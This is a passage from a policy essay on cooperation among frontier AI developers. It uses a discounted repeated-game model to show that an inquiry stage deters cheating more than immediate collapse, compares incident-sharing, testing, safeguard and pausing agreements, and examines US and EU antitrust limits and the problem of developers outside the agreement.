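As before, compliance is worth c = 1 per quarter compared with a joint race, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. At first the agreement has no inquiry stage, so suspicion alone ends it. A breach leads to collapse 70% of the time (d = 0.7). In a quarter when everyone complies, there is a 20% chance (f = 0.2) that a new data centre or a gap in someone's records mistakenly triggers a collapse, or about 7% for each of the three developers.

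By the condition derived earlier, the agreement is worth V = 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.6, to a developer that complies. A breach puts 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.2) × 3.6, or about 1.6, of that value at risk, so the agreement holds if the temptation g is no larger than this.

Now suppose every suspicion leads to an inquiry, in which the intermediary reads the logs and talks to staff. The inquiry clears three out of four false suspicions but also clears one real breach in seven. This lowers f to 0.05 and d to 0.6. V rises to about 6.9, and the agreement withstands a temptation of 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.05) × 6.9, or about 3.4.

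| | Collapse on suspicion | Inquiry first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a breach ends the agreement | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that an honest quarter ends it | 20% | 5% |
| Average life if everyone is honest | 5 quarters | 20 quarters |
| Largest temptation it withstands | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The agreement with an inquiry deters more cheating than immediate collapse does, even though it catches fewer cheats, because a developer has more to lose from an agreement that is likely to last. It would deter as much as immediate collapse even if the inquiry let so many cheats go that a breach ended the agreement only 31% of the time. The extra deterrence can also offset a lasting advantage from cheating. A lead worth 0.2 in every later quarter is worth 1.8 today, and the agreement with an inquiry could hold even if cheating brought both that lead and a one-off gain of 1.6.

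A lenient inquiry is worse than no inquiry. If it clears half of all suspicions, whether true or false, d falls to 0.35 and f to 0.1, and the agreement withstands a temptation of only 1.2. An inquiry helps by distinguishing the guilty from the innocent, which requires the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR.

The inquiry also needs to be quick. The figure of 3.4 assumes that it ends before the next quarter begins. If it takes a whole quarter, and a developer that will be caught cheats again in the meantime, the figure falls to about 2. The suspected run should therefore pause during the inquiry. An honest developer would lose some time, so the intermediary needs a deadline of days or a few weeks.

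No inquiry can make up for a developer's expectation that the race will end very soon. If a developer expects it to be over in about a year, δ is at most 0.75. At that value, the agreement withstands 1.4 with an inquiry and 0.9 without one.

### Which agreements need the most insight

The table starts with the agreement that needs the least insight into a rival.

| Agreement | What the others must be able to see | Nearest arrangement in late 2026 |
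|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | The reports, and enough outside evidence to notice a missing one | The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement |
| Common testing | That each developer ran the agreed tests on the model it released | The exchange of tests between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 |
| Minimum safeguards | That security and monitoring work inside the company every day | The White House Accord, which lets no signatory see another's results |
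| Coordinated pausing | Test results for unreleased models, and that similar work has stopped elsewhere | None |
| General slowdown | All large-scale computing, the pace of research, and how each developer would act if it fell behind | None |

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. In March 2025 its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A member that withholds information gains little competitively, and the others lose only a warning they would not have had without the agreement, so they can tolerate not knowing whether a rival has told them everything.

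In November 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, signed a "Paris call" promising to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Nobody has yet explained how anyone will enforce these promises.

The three largest developers also want a permanent standards body. It would be modeled on the American self-regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

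Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide that work with the government's testing centre. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was among those being considered for scientific adviser.

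SAFA would therefore help most with the middle of the table, where developers now lack common tests and comparable audits. It would help less if it could only publish standards. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a duty to fix what the testers find. The financial self-regulator and INPO each have a government agency behind them, but SAFA so far has none.

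In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most detailed scheme for coordinated pausing. Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. They resume once the danger has been investigated and they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme is easier to accept than a general slowdown because developers pause only for a specific reason. But it relies on the developer with the dangerous model to report a failure that will halt its own work. That developer therefore has an incentive to avoid finding the failure, and could run weak tests or put off the strong ones. Anthropic complained of the same incentive in its old policy, and it is stronger here because competitors also learn of the failure. A trailing developer might be tempted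 to report a doubtful failure in order to stop the leader. An outside assessor would have to run the tests, on a schedule that no developer controls, and decide which other models count as similar.

A general slowdown also requires the parties to detect work that does not fail any test or use an unusual amount of computing. They would need most of the technical checks that do not yet exist, and some confidence about what a rival would do after an unexpected breakthrough.

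### Competition law

The terms that make an agreement work can also make it illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal outright, including agreements to restrict output. Felstead warns that a court could put a coordinated pause in this category, since rivals would be agreeing to hold back new models. The terms that make a pause effective, which are commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection, also prove that an agreement exists.

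Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to an argument about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who can sue whatever the federal government decides.

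The suspicion has some historical basis. In 1969 American carmakers settled a case in which the federal government accused them of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the technology.

The law treats the versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme very differently, according to Felstead:

- If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
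- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. One company's failure still holds back another's product, however.
- If the developers sign a pausing agreement with each other, a court may condemn it without considering their reasons.
- If a statute orders them to stop at certain thresholds, most of the problem disappears, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

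By this reckoning the three-developer agreement is legally dangerous. Separate contracts with the intermediary would reduce the risk without removing it.

European law is no more permissive. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty expressly prohibits agreements that limit or control production, technical development or investment. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The law exempts agreements that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition. A joint delay by all the leading developers would have trouble meeting the last condition. Companies with a novel question can ask the Commission for informal guidance.

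The forms of cooperation with less antitrust risk are mostly those that require little insight into developers' work. The American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that this does not necessarily cover coordination over pace, capabilities or release dates. It advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, share as little commercially sensitive information as possible and keep making their own decisions. Using an intermediary that reports only compliance would help limit the information shared, but a binding delay is hard to reconcile with companies making their own decisions.

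AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging", and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. But Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law allowed some coordination on safety and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern.

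Developers can already ask the department to state, in a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance, which antitrust experts were still calling for on 17 November in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them opposed an exemption, and one doubted that agencies or courts should weigh safety against competition at all.

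Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a narrower proposal on 23 July, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would protect companies that share information about AI security risks. According to PolicyRisk (2026), companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for security, and the bill would not excuse price-fixing or dividing up markets. It would make exchanging incident reports safer but offer little reassurance to developers that agreed to delay their training runs.

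Existing law also offers only partial protection from antitrust liability. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* cites the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress wrote for joint research and production. The law firm adds that directors who agree to slow down must consider their duties to shareholders. A mandatory rule would ease both problems. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to admit outside evaluators. The act would give every American developer some of the evidence that an agreement needs, even if the developers had not made one.

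### Developers outside the agreement

Every arrangement in the table leaves somebody out. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris call. SAFA's planners did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models at first. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

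An outsider can weaken an agreement without any member cheating. Suppose there is a 10% chance each quarter that an outsider catches up and makes the three-developer agreement pointless. The members' discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the largest temptation the agreement with an inquiry can withstand falls from 3.4 to 1.9.

Members with a lead can still exercise some restraint without immediately losing it. If they are six months ahead and slow to half speed while outsiders continue at full speed, their lead will take a year to disappear. It may last longer because Chinese developers progress partly by distillation, which means training models on the answers of American ones. When the leaders slow down, their followers have less to copy. Schiff and Banks's bill covers this kind of copying, so members could warn each other about it with less legal risk.

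The agreement could let members resume full speed when an outsider gets too close. Such a clause needs an observable trigger, such as an outsider releasing a model that reaches an agreed score on tests run by the intermediary. Without one, any member that wanted to speed up could use a rumour from Beijing as justification. Even a good trigger would miss a model that an outsider keeps secret.

Governments can regulate some outsiders by setting conditions for access to their markets. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate safety rules for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, with a new regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists independent evaluation and rapid incident reports among the planned duties, though the government had not yet published a draft or defined which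 companies the rules would cover. If larger markets did the same, a foreign developer would have to accept some outside checks or give up those customers. Such rules are hard to apply to a model that people have already downloaded, or one that a developer uses only in its own country.

Musk has proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies test each other's models before release. This is a sensible first step with a Chinese developer, because the companies need to see only the finished models and nobody has to slow down. A joint limit on training would need checks inside Chinese data centres, which the Chinese government would have to allow.

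Some agreements remain worthwhile even if the outsiders never join. American developers that share reports about escaped agents can each fix the same weakness, whatever happens in China. Minimum safeguards also keep most of their value, because a stolen or uncontrolled model does harm wherever it came from. But a general slowdown loses value each month that a capable outsider gains on its members.
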